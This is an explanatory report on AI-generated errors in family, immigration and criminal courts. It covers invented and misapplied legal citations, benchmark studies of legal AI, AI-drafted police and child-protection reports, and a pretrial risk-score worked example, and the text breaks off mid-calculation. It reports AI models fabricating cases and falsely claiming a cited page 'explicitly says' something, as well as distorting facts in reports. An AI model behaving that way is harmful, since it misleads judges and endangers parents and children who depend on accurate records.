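In *Daghra v. Hinkley*, a federal case in Michigan, the false citation came from the government. The case concerned immigration detention, which follows different rules from criminal bail. An immigration judge had granted Daghra release on a $35,000 bond, but a regulation automatically suspended that decision while an appeal was pending. Daghra challenged the suspension in federal court.

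The government's lawyers replied that the court had no power to second-guess bond decisions, and quoted a 2018 appeals court ruling called *Taylor v. Hott*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination* reports that Judge Hala Jarbou looked up the citation and found that the cited page was part of a decision about commercial arbitration. She found no case of that name from that appeals court, and no federal case containing the quoted words. By the time she ruled, in July 2026, the suspension had expired and Daghra could pay the bond and leave, so she dismissed the challenge as moot. She imposed no sanction.

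If she had believed the citation and the suspension had still been in force, the citation could have given her a reason not to consider the challenge at all. An invented case about jurisdiction can do more damage than one about how to weigh the evidence, because the detained person may never get a ruling on the merits.

In the New York custody case *Julien v. Arthur* (2026), the family court gave the mother sole custody after finding, among other things, that the father had assaulted her in front of the child. The father appealed without a lawyer and claimed that the judge was biased. The only authority he cited for this was a decision that does not exist. His brief also contained four unfilled placeholders, including one where the "Appellant" was supposed to supply details of the false facts he was alleging.

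The mother's brief pointed out the fictional case and asked the court to dismiss the appeal. The father apologised and said he had trusted his research tools. The judges fined him $250 but still considered his arguments, and said they did not hold his use of AI against him. They upheld the custody order because the hearing evidence supported it. His bias claim would have failed even with a real precedent, since he had never asked the family court judge to step aside.

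In the English Court of Appeal case *D (A Child) (Recusal)* (2025), a mother without a lawyer disagreed with a district judge's decision not to make findings of domestic abuse against the father. In January 2025 she asked the judge to recuse himself, meaning to withdraw from the case because of bias. Suesspicious Minds (2025), a blog on child law, reports that she enclosed 60 single-spaced pages of grounds. Some of the authorities she cited did not exist, and her later written argument for the Court of Appeal mixed nonexistent cases with irrelevant ones, according to the Law Gazette. She accepted that she had used AI to help prepare that argument.

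The district judge withdrew, as the mother wanted, but there is no sign that the false citations in her document persuaded him. According to Solicitors Journal's *D (A Child) (Recusal)*, the Court of Appeal set the recusal aside because the process had been unfair to the father, who had no proper chance to respond. The court found nothing in the judgment or the transcript to support the claim of apparent bias, and sent the mother's remaining grounds of appeal to another judge. Lord Justice Baker accepted that she had not meant to mislead anyone and said it was understandable that people without lawyers turn to AI.

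| Case | Who cited the invented authority | Did it enter a ruling? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Torres Campos* (dog) | Munoz and her lawyer, then Torres's lawyer in the draft order | Yes | Order affirmed; $5,000 sanction |
| *Shahid* (divorce) | The husband's lawyer | Yes | Order vacated; $2,500 penalty |
| *Daghra* (immigration bond) | The government's lawyers | No | Challenge moot; no sanction |
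| *Julien* (child custody) | The father, who had no lawyer | No | Custody order upheld; $250 sanction |
| *D (A Child)* (child arrangements) | The mother, who had no lawyer | No sign that it did | Recusal set aside for unfair process |

In both family cases where false legal authority appeared in a trial court's order, it was discovered only on appeal. Most people who lose in family court never appeal, so other orders may contain false authority that nobody has found.

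### What the count of cases measures

Charlotin's database contained 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The LA Times reported a total of 1,174 in March 2026, about 750 of them from American courts. By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 from American courts, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data and took the figures from the database's own page. People without lawyers accounted for 885 of the American entries, or 59%.

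Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of punishments.

There is no published share for family or detention cases, but Vaquill's breakdown gives a rough upper limit for family law among the 587 American entries that involve a lawyer. The most common fields in those entries were contract, tort, civil rights and employment, the last with 61 entries. Family law can therefore account for at most 61, about 10%, unless some are among the 63 entries with no field recorded. The limit does not apply to people without lawyers, who are common in family courts. Case names identify some family cases, such as *In re the Marriage of Joanne Rodrigues and Nathan Craig*, in which Charlotin counted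 nine fabricated authorities, but many other entries show only two surnames.

An error rate would require the number of AI-assisted filings, which nobody knows. The number of recorded cases is roughly a product of four quantities:

recorded cases = F × e × d × w

F is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, e is the share that contain invented authority, d is the share of those errors that someone notices, and w is the share of noticed errors that a judge discusses in a decision Charlotin finds. Suppose there are 100,000 filings, 5% contain invented authority, someone notices a fifth of those errors, and half of the noticed errors appear in a decision Charlotin finds. The database would contain 500 of the 5,000 errors. If opponents noticed twice as many false citations, the count would double to 1,000 even if the error rate stayed the same.

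The rapid growth since 2025 may therefore reflect more use of AI, more errors per filing, more checking, or judges being more willing to write about the problem. The database cannot separate these causes. The law professor Eugene Volokh told the LA Times that he suspects many cases go undetected for each one that a court discusses.

Invented citations are probably caught less often than average in disputes between parents, where there is often no opposing lawyer to look them up. Many family rulings are also unpublished, so even an error the judge notices may never reach the database. A low count of family cases would be weak evidence that invented authority is rare in family disputes.

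## Real authority cited for what it does not say

A misapplied authority is a real source cited for a proposition it does not support, or a real legal test stated wrongly. On 19 October 2026, Charlotin's database listed 2,203 court matters. In 933 of them (42%), a real authority was cited for something it does not support, according to *Commit or Abstain?*. One filing can contain both invented and misrepresented authorities. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin counts ten fabricated cases and seven misrepresented ones in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York case better known for its invented citations.

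### Five kinds of misapplication

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real source supports a legal claim only if it fits the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the case. The source must also carry enough legal weight, since a dissent or a blog post can't substitute for a statute. In one example, an answer cites a federal appeal rule for a 30-day deadline. The rule exists and is on the right topic, but the answer is too broad because the 30 days apply to most civil cases, while a criminal defendant usually has only 14.

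| Type | Example | How to find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong holding | A decision about whether a child should testify, cited for a rule about unfair procedure | Read the decision |
| Wrong legal test | A statute that lists alternatives, described as if one of them were compulsory | Read the exact wording |
| Wrong jurisdiction | A California custody decision presented to a Texas judge as binding | Know which courts bind this one |
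| Superseded law | A decision that a higher court has since overruled | Check how later courts treated it |
| Correct rule, wrong facts | *Santosky* cited to demand clear and convincing evidence in a dispute between two parents | Compare the two cases |

Looking up a citation only tests whether it matches a document. All five errors pass that test, because whether a source supports a claim also depends on the claim and on the case before the court. Even reading the source may not be enough. *Who Checks the Citations?* points out that CourtListener, a free database of American decisions, does not record whether a decision is still good law. A parent who can't afford a commercial service could read an entire custody decision there without learning that it had been overruled.

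### A choice of four becomes a requirement

In *H. C. v. Contreras*, a misstated test passed from a lawyer's brief into a ruling about a child's safety. The California Court of Appeal decided the case on 28 May 2026 in an unpublished opinion, which other litigants generally cannot cite as precedent.

H. C. was born in 2016. His parents separated in 2019 and shared physical custody. Separately from their custody case, his mother asked a Fresno County court for a protective order on his behalf, alleging that his father had recently hit him four times and had hit him at least once before. She supplied dozens of photographs and an opinion from a doctor she had hired. The doctor thought an injury to the boy's neck was consistent with partial ligature marks, the kind a cord might leave, but also with the father's explanation. Child Protective Services opened an investigation after a doctor reported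 that the boy said his father had pushed him down four times. The father denied any abuse.

After the judge heard four days of evidence, the father's lawyer filed a closing brief with two legal errors. One was a citation to *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.* (2005) on what counts as disturbing someone's peace. That case does not exist. A real 2004 case of the same name concerns a father's request to change a custody order.

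The other error concerned section 6203 of California's Family Code, which defines abuse by listing four alternatives:

- **A:** intentionally or recklessly causing bodily injury, or trying to
- **B:** sexual assault
- **C:** making someone reasonably fear imminent serious bodily injury to themselves or another person
- **D:** behaviour that a court could prohibit under section 6320, such as harassment or disturbing the peace

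The brief stated that section 6203 "requires" C. The difference is easier to see in logical form:

Statute: abuse ⇔ A or B or C or D

Brief: abuse ⇒ C, and therefore: not C ⇒ not abuse

Each of the four conditions can be true or false, which gives 16 combinations. Under the statute, 15 of them count as abuse, but if C is compulsory, at most eight do. The two versions disagree about the seven combinations in which C is false and at least one other condition is true. The combinations are not equally common, so these counts don't show how often the mistake would change a result. But one of the seven is an ordinary situation in which a parent has deliberately hurt a child who does not expect an imminent serious injury.

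The mother's evidence of hitting, pushing and a neck injury was mainly relevant to A, which concerns what the father did. A requires neither a serious injury nor any fear, and California law lets a judge issue a protective order on reasonable proof of a past act of abuse. C concerns what someone reasonably fears is about to happen. Once C became compulsory, the photographs and medical evidence could help the mother only if they showed such a fear. A judge who was certain that the father had injured his son on purpose could still have had to refuse the order.

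The brief also narrowed C by leaving out the words about injury to another person, which could cover a mother's fear for her son. The passage containing the invented case made D harder to prove by stating that behaviour must be persistent, egregious and intended to disturb the victim's peace.

The mother's lawyer promptly told the judge that the case did not exist and that section 6203 did not require fear of immediate harm. The judge ruled for the father anyway, in wording almost identical to his lawyer's. She changed "Bethany", the mother's name, to "Mother" and dropped "objectively" before "reasonable". Both documents had a space after the section sign for section 6320 but not for section 6203. The appeal judges thought this slip indicated she might have copied and pasted the passage. The opinion does not explain why she kept it after the warning.

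The appeal court cited *Torres Campos*, its state's earlier decision about the dog, and held that relying on the fictional case and misreading the statute were both clear legal errors. It also criticised the judge for never answering the mother's request for a statement of decision, which would have set out the facts and law behind the ruling. The court reversed the ruling about 17 months after it was made and sent the case to a different trial judge. It did not decide whether the father had abused his son, and it accepted that a judge applying the correct law might still refuse the order.

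The opinion never mentions AI. Language models often invent cases, but lawyers also misread statutes without using AI, so *H. C.* is not proof of an AI error. It is better evidence that checking whether a cited authority exists is a weak safeguard. That check would have missed this mistake because section 6203 is real. To catch it, a reader had to compare the brief with four short items in the statute. The mother's lawyer did so, but the mother still lost in the trial court.

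### Two leading English cases, misused

In *D (A Child) (Recusal)*, a mother without a lawyer cited two of the best-known decisions in English family law for propositions they do not contain. She made both citations in her written argument to the Court of Appeal, which gave judgment on 9 December 2025.

The first was *Re B (Children)* (2008), in which the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, set out the standard of proof in children's cases. She cited it for the claim that the father's choice to ignore unhelpful correspondence showed "wilful evasion" and damaged his credibility. No precedent could establish a claim about how one particular man behaved, so a careful reader could reject the citation without opening *Re B*.

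The misuse of *Re W (Children)* (2010) is harder to spot. The mother cited it for the proposition that findings from a procedurally compromised process cannot stand, which sounds like a legal principle, but the Supreme Court was considering when a child should give evidence in family proceedings. The case name is also easy to confuse with others, because English family judgments often identify families only by an initial. A different *Re W*, from 2020, does concern a judge's withdrawal and its effect on earlier findings, and the Court of Appeal relied on it in *D*. Someone who half remembered the 2020 case might find the 2010 citation convincing, though even the 2020 case would have been poor support, because the court there restored the findings. Nobody established whether a language model had confused the two cases, and the mother's admission that she used AI concerned her earlier request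 for the district judge to withdraw.

The father's lawyers pointed out the errors, and the outcome of the appeal did not depend on either case. Lord Justice Baker wrote that all parties, with or without a lawyer, must make sure that the cases they cite are genuine and support the point. A parent can search for a case to check that it exists, but checking that it supports the point requires reading and understanding the judgment.

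### Measured error rates

The main tests cover general American law rather than custody or bail. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), a Stanford-led study first released in 2024, found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The researchers fixed their methods in advance, which makes the result more trustworthy, but the products may have changed since 2024.

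Newer evidence about those companies' tools is mostly anecdotal. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a recent failure, addressed by a federal appeals court in *United States v. Farris* (2026), as a sign that tools with a built-in search still err. In October 2026, another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. In the defender's example, a tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity might describe a split between courts and cite a case that does not match the tool's description. These accounts show that the problem continues, but not how often it occurs.

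Vals AI's *VLAIR*, released in October 2025, compared four products with a group of lawyers on 200 questions typical of private practice. Accuracy made up 50% of the score and required a correct answer with no incorrect elements. The quality of cited sources made up 40%, and presentation 10%. All four products, including ChatGPT, beat the lawyers. One vendor, Alexi, advertised an accuracy score of 80% against the lawyers' 71%, which suggests that about one answer in five still contained a mistake.

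The largest vendors were missing from that test, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Another company, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. It said the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). If companies that expect a poor result are more likely to stay out, the published scores will overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

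*Commit or Abstain?* tested what models do when none of the holdings offered is correct. Each question contained an excerpt from a court opinion that cited a case, and the model had to choose the holding that the court attributed to that case. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, a similar holding from another case replaced the correct one, so the right answer was "none of these". Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. When the correct holding was present, they wrongly chose "none" less than 8% of the time.

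A model is in much the same position when a legal search finds only near misses. A father might ask for a decision that favours equal parenting time for infants, and the search might return only decisions about older children. If the model behaves as it did in the test, it will often present the closest one as support. But the percentages probably overstate the risk with the best products. Most of the models tested were small and cheap, and those with a reasoning setting ran on the lowest level above none. The models also had to answer with a single letter.

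### Catching someone else's mistake

A model might do better as a checker if it is given the source. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered some of about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. Fourteen model configurations read each passage alongside the cited text and judged whether the text supported the claim. They caught 93% to 100% of the errors when Verma had substituted an unrelated case, but 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs when Verma had changed only the page number within the correct case.

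In one example, a court had cited page 364 of a decision about a Trump casino for the principle that readers must take statements in context. Verma changed the citation to page 371, which discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation. It attributed to page 371 a sentence about context that is not there, claiming that the page "explicitly says" it. A lawyer who read only this explanation would have had good reason to believe it. GPT-5 gave similar false explanations in roughly two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed.

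A wrong page number is an imperfect stand-in for a wrong holding, because the case may support the claim a few pages away. Verma does not claim that his alterations match the errors that models make in practice. He also left out statutes, so the test would not have covered the error about section 6203. His legal analysts disagreed with the intended answer for 12% to 16% of the labels they gave, so some "missed" errors may not have been errors.

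*Who Checks the Citations?* tested how well AI models find citation errors, including false statements of a case's holding. GPT-5, with access to legal and web searches, found 83% of the false holdings but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Only 41% of all the passages it flagged contained an error. Most other models found far fewer of the false holdings. Some of the false holdings came from models tested in 2024, whose mistakes may be easier to spot than a current model's.

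False alarms matter because most citations are correct. Suppose a set of briefs contains 100 citations, ten of them with the wrong page. At the rates Verma found for GPT-5.4 on court opinions with high reasoning effort, the model would flag about six of the ten errors and 12 of the 90 correct citations, so two-thirds of its warnings would be false. Four errors would remain among the 82 citations it did not flag, and someone who trusted the model would not look for them.

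### Will better models remove the problem?

There is some support for the idea. The AI products in the Vals test beat lawyers, and Verma found that more reasoning effort helped GPT-5.4 catch more errors with slightly fewer false alarms. But a model can also catch more errors simply by distrusting everything. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of errors caught gives a rough correction. A model that flags citations at random scores zero, and a perfect one scores 100. For wrong page numbers in court opinions, Verma's results give:

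| Model | Errors caught | Correct citations flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 25.7 |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 43.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 46.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.9% | 12.8% | 35.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 32.4 |

OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but only slightly after that. Without extra reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 32.9, well below GPT-5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer and larger than Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored higher on briefs (70.8 against 62.8) but no higher on court opinions. Among the models Verma tested, newer ones were sometimes better at this task, but none removed the problem. Stronger models were available by October 2026 and might do better.

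A drop in invented citations is weak evidence that models misapply real ones less often. *Who Checks the Citations?* gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of false citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.6% with GPT-5.1. Those figures count only nonexistent cases and mismatched names, so they would not include a real case cited for the wrong rule. The Colombian test found far more wrong provisions than nonexistent ones.

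A lower error rate per citation may also fail to make a whole brief safer, because newer models tend to cite more cases. If each citation has an independent chance q of being misapplied, the chance that a brief with n citations contains at least one such error is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each citation has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 15 citations is about 26%. If a better model halves the error rate but the number of citations doubles, the chance is still about 26%.

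Some errors also depend on information the user never supplied. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that the products in the Vals test struggled with questions that spanned several jurisdictions. Separated parents may live in different states, and a mother who doesn't mention that her child moved last year may receive an accurate account of the wrong state's law. A correct answer also doesn't help if the judge disregards it. In *H. C.*, the mother's lawyer gave the judge a correct account of section 6203 before the ruling.

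## AI-written reports and false facts

In *H. C.*, the mother's lawyer needed only a copy of California's Family Code to show that the father's brief had misstated the law, but the lawyer could not have looked up how many times the father had hit his son. Often only someone who was there can correct an error about that kind of fact, and that person may be a small child or have a reason to lie.

Police officers and social workers made factual mistakes in reports long before they had AI. Generative AI adds a step in which software that did not observe the events writes the text the court reads, using notes or a recording from the officer or social worker.

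### Four kinds of factual error

Suppose a social worker's notes from a home visit read: "Dad says he shouted at Tom on Sunday. Tom relaxed with him today. Flat messy, plenty of food." An AI-written report based on these notes could go wrong in four ways.

| Error | Meaning | Example in the finished report |
|---|---|---|
| Invented event | The report describes something that did not happen | "Tom said he was afraid of his father." |
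| Omission | The report leaves out something that matters | No mention that Tom was relaxed or that there was food |
| Changed emphasis | The facts are roughly right, but the wording makes them seem more or less serious | "The father admitted verbal aggression in a squalid home." |
| Lost provenance | Nobody can tell which words are the witness's | "The father described losing control." |

AI transcription software can add statements that no one made. Fortune (2024) reported that when a speaker said a boy was going to take an umbrella, OpenAI's transcription program, Whisper, added that he had killed a number of people. Researchers judged nearly 40% of the invented passages they found to be harmful or concerning because a reader could misunderstand the speaker. The software they studied was older than today's. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a classification of such harms that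 includes false words in the transcript of a trial or a prison phone call, which could affect a decision to jail someone.

Omissions are harder to notice than false facts because nothing in the report looks wrong. A careful check of each fact can still miss a change in emphasis. The source of a statement can also be lost, even when the report is entirely accurate. If the father denies in court that he spoke of losing control, the social worker may not remember whether those words came from him or from the software. A lawyer who wants to test the statement then has no original to compare it with.

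### The Quidera ruling

Just after midnight on 29 October 2026, an Arizona state trooper stopped Anthony Quidera on Interstate 10 in Phoenix. The trooper reported that Quidera's car had been going over 100 mph in a 65 mph zone, drifting out of its lane and using the left shoulder. According to ABC15, a Phoenix television station, the trooper also described a smell of alcohol, bloodshot and watery eyes, all six signs of impairment on an eye-movement test, and several open containers in the car. Quidera allegedly declined a preliminary breath test. Police arrested him for driving under the influence, speeding and having an open container.

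The report ended with a disclosure that the trooper had generated it "with assistance from Truleo AI", a drafting tool, and that all its facts came from the trooper's own account. At Quidera's first appearance, Commissioner Daniel Fenzel of the Maricopa County Superior Court released him. Set out step by step, his argument was:

1. A court can find probable cause only from facts that it can weigh.
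2. The facts against Quidera came from the trooper's narrative.
3. The trooper had generated this narrative with the help of AI, and its facts were "based" on the trooper's original account.
4. The court did not have the original account, or any explanation of how much the AI had contributed.
5. The court therefore could not tell whether AI had written some or all of the allegations.
6. Without knowing that, it could not weigh them, so it could not find probable cause "at this time".

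The last step is the most doubtful, because nobody showed that any fact in the report was wrong and probable cause is a fairly low standard. Suppose the software had an independent 10% chance of inventing each of the four signs of drinking (the smell, the eyes, the test result and the containers). The chance that it invented at least one would be about 34%, but the chance that it invented all four would be one in 10,000. The speeding allegation did not depend on any of these signs.

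However, the chances may not be independent. If the trooper had typed only that a drunk driver had failed the eye test, a language model could easily have added the smell and the watery eyes, because both are standard details in drink-driving reports. Officers included the same details before AI, so their presence is not evidence that a model invented them. But the court could not rule this out without the original account.

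A second objection is that the trooper had adopted the text. People often sign statements that a lawyer or colleague drafted, and courts hold the signer responsible. On this view, it does not matter who first wrote that Quidera smelled of alcohol, as long as the trooper swears to it. The objection is good if the trooper read the draft carefully and remembered the stop, but weaker if the trooper skimmed it. The disclosure did not mention any review, and Fenzel included the trooper's signature among the things that AI might have produced.

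The department does require a review. ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) quotes department representative Raul Garcia as saying that troopers must compare the draft with body-camera footage and other evidence. They must verify times, names, locations and actions, and correct any errors. A supervisor then reviews the report, and troopers must complete training before using the tool. Troopers who followed these rules would catch many mistakes. But a camera can't record a smell, so the supervisor would also have to rely on the trooper's memory of it.

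The ruling also penalizes officers for disclosing their use of AI. If the trooper had used the same software but deleted the last few lines, Fenzel would have had no reason to question the narrative and would likely have found probable cause. Officers who learn this may stop mentioning AI, which would leave courts less informed. Asking for the trooper's notes or footage would have addressed the missing information more directly, although a court may have little time to wait for them at a first appearance.

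ABC15 found court records showing that Quidera was charged after his release. His arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charges, was set for 12 November. He did not attend, according to a local broadcaster cited in Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI*. But Fenzel had released him for lack of probable cause, not because he expected Quidera to return, and the missed hearing is not evidence of whether the report was accurate.

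### A second ruling by the same commissioner

Later that month, Fenzel took a milder approach to another AI-assisted report. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* describes the arrest of a woman in Gilbert, Arizona, after a domestic disturbance on 12 November. The officer had used Axon's Draft One, which drafts a narrative from body-camera audio. Unlike the trooper, this officer said they had reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits and believed it was accurate.

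Fenzel found probable cause for two misdemeanours, but wrote that "the weight of evidence is limited" because he had little information about the AI's contribution. He rejected a felony assault charge for a different reason. The narrative did not show that anyone reasonably feared imminent injury, since it stated that the woman had made no specific threats and had not moved towards the alleged victim.

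Gilbert police later told ABC15 that one victim had reported the woman holding a knife in front of their face. ABC15 does not say whether this was in the narrative. If the draft left it out, the prosecution may have lost its most serious charge as a result. AI errors in police reports can therefore help the accused as well as harm them, and the defence has no reason to point out errors that help.

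The two rulings suggest that Fenzel doesn't reject a report just because AI was used, and that it may help if the officer states that they reviewed it. But the cases differed in other ways, and two rulings are too few to establish a rule. Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who was raising these concerns, so the same report might be accepted or rejected depending on which commissioner was on duty.

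Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the county prosecutor's office sent police a sample disclosure for officers who had used AI only for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity. The disclosure makes the officer responsible for the facts but doesn't identify which words the officer chose. It also fits Draft One badly, because Draft One writes the first version of the narrative.

### The doll in a child protection report

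The best-documented error in a children's case comes from the Australian state of Victoria. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's information commissioner (OVIC), concerns a report that a worker drafted in about September 2023. A young child's parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. The Children's Court had already removed the child under interim orders, and the worker's report was meant to help it decide what protection the child needed next.

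The report first recorded that the father had used a doll for sexual purposes. It later cited the doll as a strength, saying the parents had given the child "age-appropriate toys". The report also referred to "alleged misconduct" and described the adults as caring and supportive. The worker's department told investigators that this wording minimised the risk to the child.

This was mainly an error of emphasis. The doll existed, and in another home it might have been a good toy. A checker who asked only whether the child had suitable toys could have approved the sentence. The harm came from treating evidence of danger as evidence of good parenting. If the court had relied on the sentence, returning the child to the parents would have looked safer than it was.

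The report's two descriptions of the doll contradicted each other, so a reader could have noticed the problem without visiting the home. The worker claimed to have checked and edited ChatGPT's output, and a team manager reviewed and signed the report, but neither caught the contradiction before the report went to court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers noticed the odd language and poor risk assessment and suspected that ChatGPT had been used.

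The department withdrew the report, submitted a replacement and told the people affected. OVIC concluded that the errors had not changed any decision about the child. The worker denied entering names and other personal details into ChatGPT, but OVIC found, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had done so. It held that the department had seriously breached its duties to keep personal information accurate and secure. In September 2024, it ordered the department to stop child protection staff using ChatGPT and similar tools, and to keep the websites blocked until 5 November 2026. The head of the department accepted the breaches but called the incident isolated.

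The department had also reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit handled over a year. Reviewers found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them, about one in eight, but this figure doesn't show how many contained errors. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether odd writing came from ChatGPT or from poor social work, which was also common in the unit. The department couldn't resolve this with its browsing logs, which recorded who had opened the ChatGPT website but not what they had typed. OVIC examined nine of the suspected documents and agreed that none had distorted the assessment of risk as badly as the report about the doll.

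One of the suspected documents illustrates lost provenance. It described a family home with empty pizza boxes, mildew creeping up the bathroom walls and air "heavy with a musty odor". These details were relevant evidence of neglect if a social worker observed them, but ChatGPT could have made them up if the worker only typed that the house was dirty and asked for a full paragraph. The family might have cleaned the house by the time of a hearing, and a parent who denied the description would have no easy way to disprove it.

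### How often AI notes are wrong

Social workers now often use AI to write both the first record of a meeting and the final report. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) explains that the tools typically record an assessment, transcribe it and summarise it in a standard template. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found 85 local authorities using AI transcription in social care. An error in an AI-written record can reach a judge months later, when another social worker relies on it for a court report.

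The institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social-care advice organisation. Many said the tools saved time and helped them build relationships with the people they worked with. But CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. Such a warning about a mother could be very damaging in a custody case, and she might not learn of it until the other side used it.

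The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers accepted full responsibility for what the tools wrote, but disagreed about how reliable the tools were and what human review should involve. Interviews can show that these errors happen, but not how often. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, the institute called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch". There appears to be no published error rate for AI-written social-work records.

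The closest measurements come from medicine, where doctors use similar tools to write up appointments. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial products, which produced 565 notes. Some of the consultations were invented, and the rest were recorded, some with actors as patients. AI models proposed thousands of possible errors, and a panel of other model runs tried to refute each of the important ones. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one important error survived this check. The rate was 24.8% without invented identities and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented.

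Some of these errors have parallels in social work. Two products described physical examinations that could not have taken place because the consultations were by telephone. On one call, the doctor said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. A product that fills in a standard template for a home visit might similarly describe a bedroom that the social worker never entered. In another consultation, two products recorded that a treatment had been given, even though the doctor had taken that statement back. If a father says "I hit him, no, I grabbed his arm", a product could record only "I hit him" in his file.

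The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. Given the same evidence, the same model confirmed 9.3% of the possible errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the notes in this test contained an error. Two clinicians who checked small samples upheld 32 of 33 findings, which suggests that the strict standard produced few false alarms. They also agreed that some of the rejected findings were real errors, so the true rate may be higher.

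AI error rates should also be compared with those of human authors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which a vendor found false statements in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same appointments. The vendor had an interest in the result, and a human rate that high suggests a broad definition of error. Still, a court that rejected AI-written notes would be relying on human notes that also contain errors.

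Longer reports are more likely to contain errors, just as briefs with more citations are. In another vendor-linked study that Fox and colleagues cite, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found invented material in 1.47% of them. If that rate applied independently to each sentence, a 50-sentence court report would have about a 52% chance of containing at least one invention.

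Many of these inventions would be trivial, and a careful author would remove some of them. But home visits may be harder to summarise than medical appointments, because several people may talk at once and disagree about what happened. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) reports that users of a medical tool complained that it confused patients' statements with those of their caregivers. In a custody case, a tool that made the same mistake could attribute a mother's allegation to the child.

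### Fabricated recordings and messages

A parent could also use AI to fabricate evidence, such as a voicemail in which the other parent seems to threaten them. This would be most dangerous in an application for an emergency protective order, because the accused parent may not be there to say that the voicemail is fake. At the full hearing, the accused parent could ask for the original file and check phone records for a call at that time. A parent who really did leave a threat could also claim that the voicemail is fake, and the judge would need the same kinds of evidence to reject that claim.

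No well-documented custody or bail ruling seems to have depended on an AI-made recording. The closest Arizona example is the criminal sentencing of Gabriel Horcasitas, who received ten years for manslaughter after a road-rage shooting. At the sentencing, the victim's sister played an AI-generated video of her dead brother speaking to the court. ABC News reports that an appeal court ordered a new sentencing on 30 September 2026 because the judge's consideration of the video had made the procedure fundamentally unfair. The appeal court found that the video had prejudiced the sentence, even though nobody could have mistaken it for a real recording.

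## How pretrial risk scores work and go wrong

A pretrial risk score can mislead a judge even though it contains no account of the arrest for a witness to dispute. Mistakes by the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) are fairly easy to study because its formula is published. Other tools are less open. COMPAS, a commercial product, considers criminal history, drug use, family, work and housing, but its owner treats the details as a trade secret, according to R Street Institute (2023).

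### Scoring one defendant

The developers of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) built it from about 750,000 cases in some 300 jurisdictions. They left out race, sex, juvenile records and anything the defendant tells an interviewer. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for each of the PSA's nine factors, two of which have a second version.

Suppose police arrest Daniel, a 22-year-old, after a fight outside a bar, and the county classes the charge as violent. He was already awaiting trial for shoplifting. He has one misdemeanour conviction, missed one hearing eight months ago and has never received a jail sentence.

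| Factor | Daniel | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | Yes | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | Yes | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and aged 20 or younger | No | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 1 | – |
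| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | None | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | One | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | No | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | No | – | 2 | – |

Daniel's totals are:

missed court: 1 + 1 + 2 = 4

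new arrest: 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7

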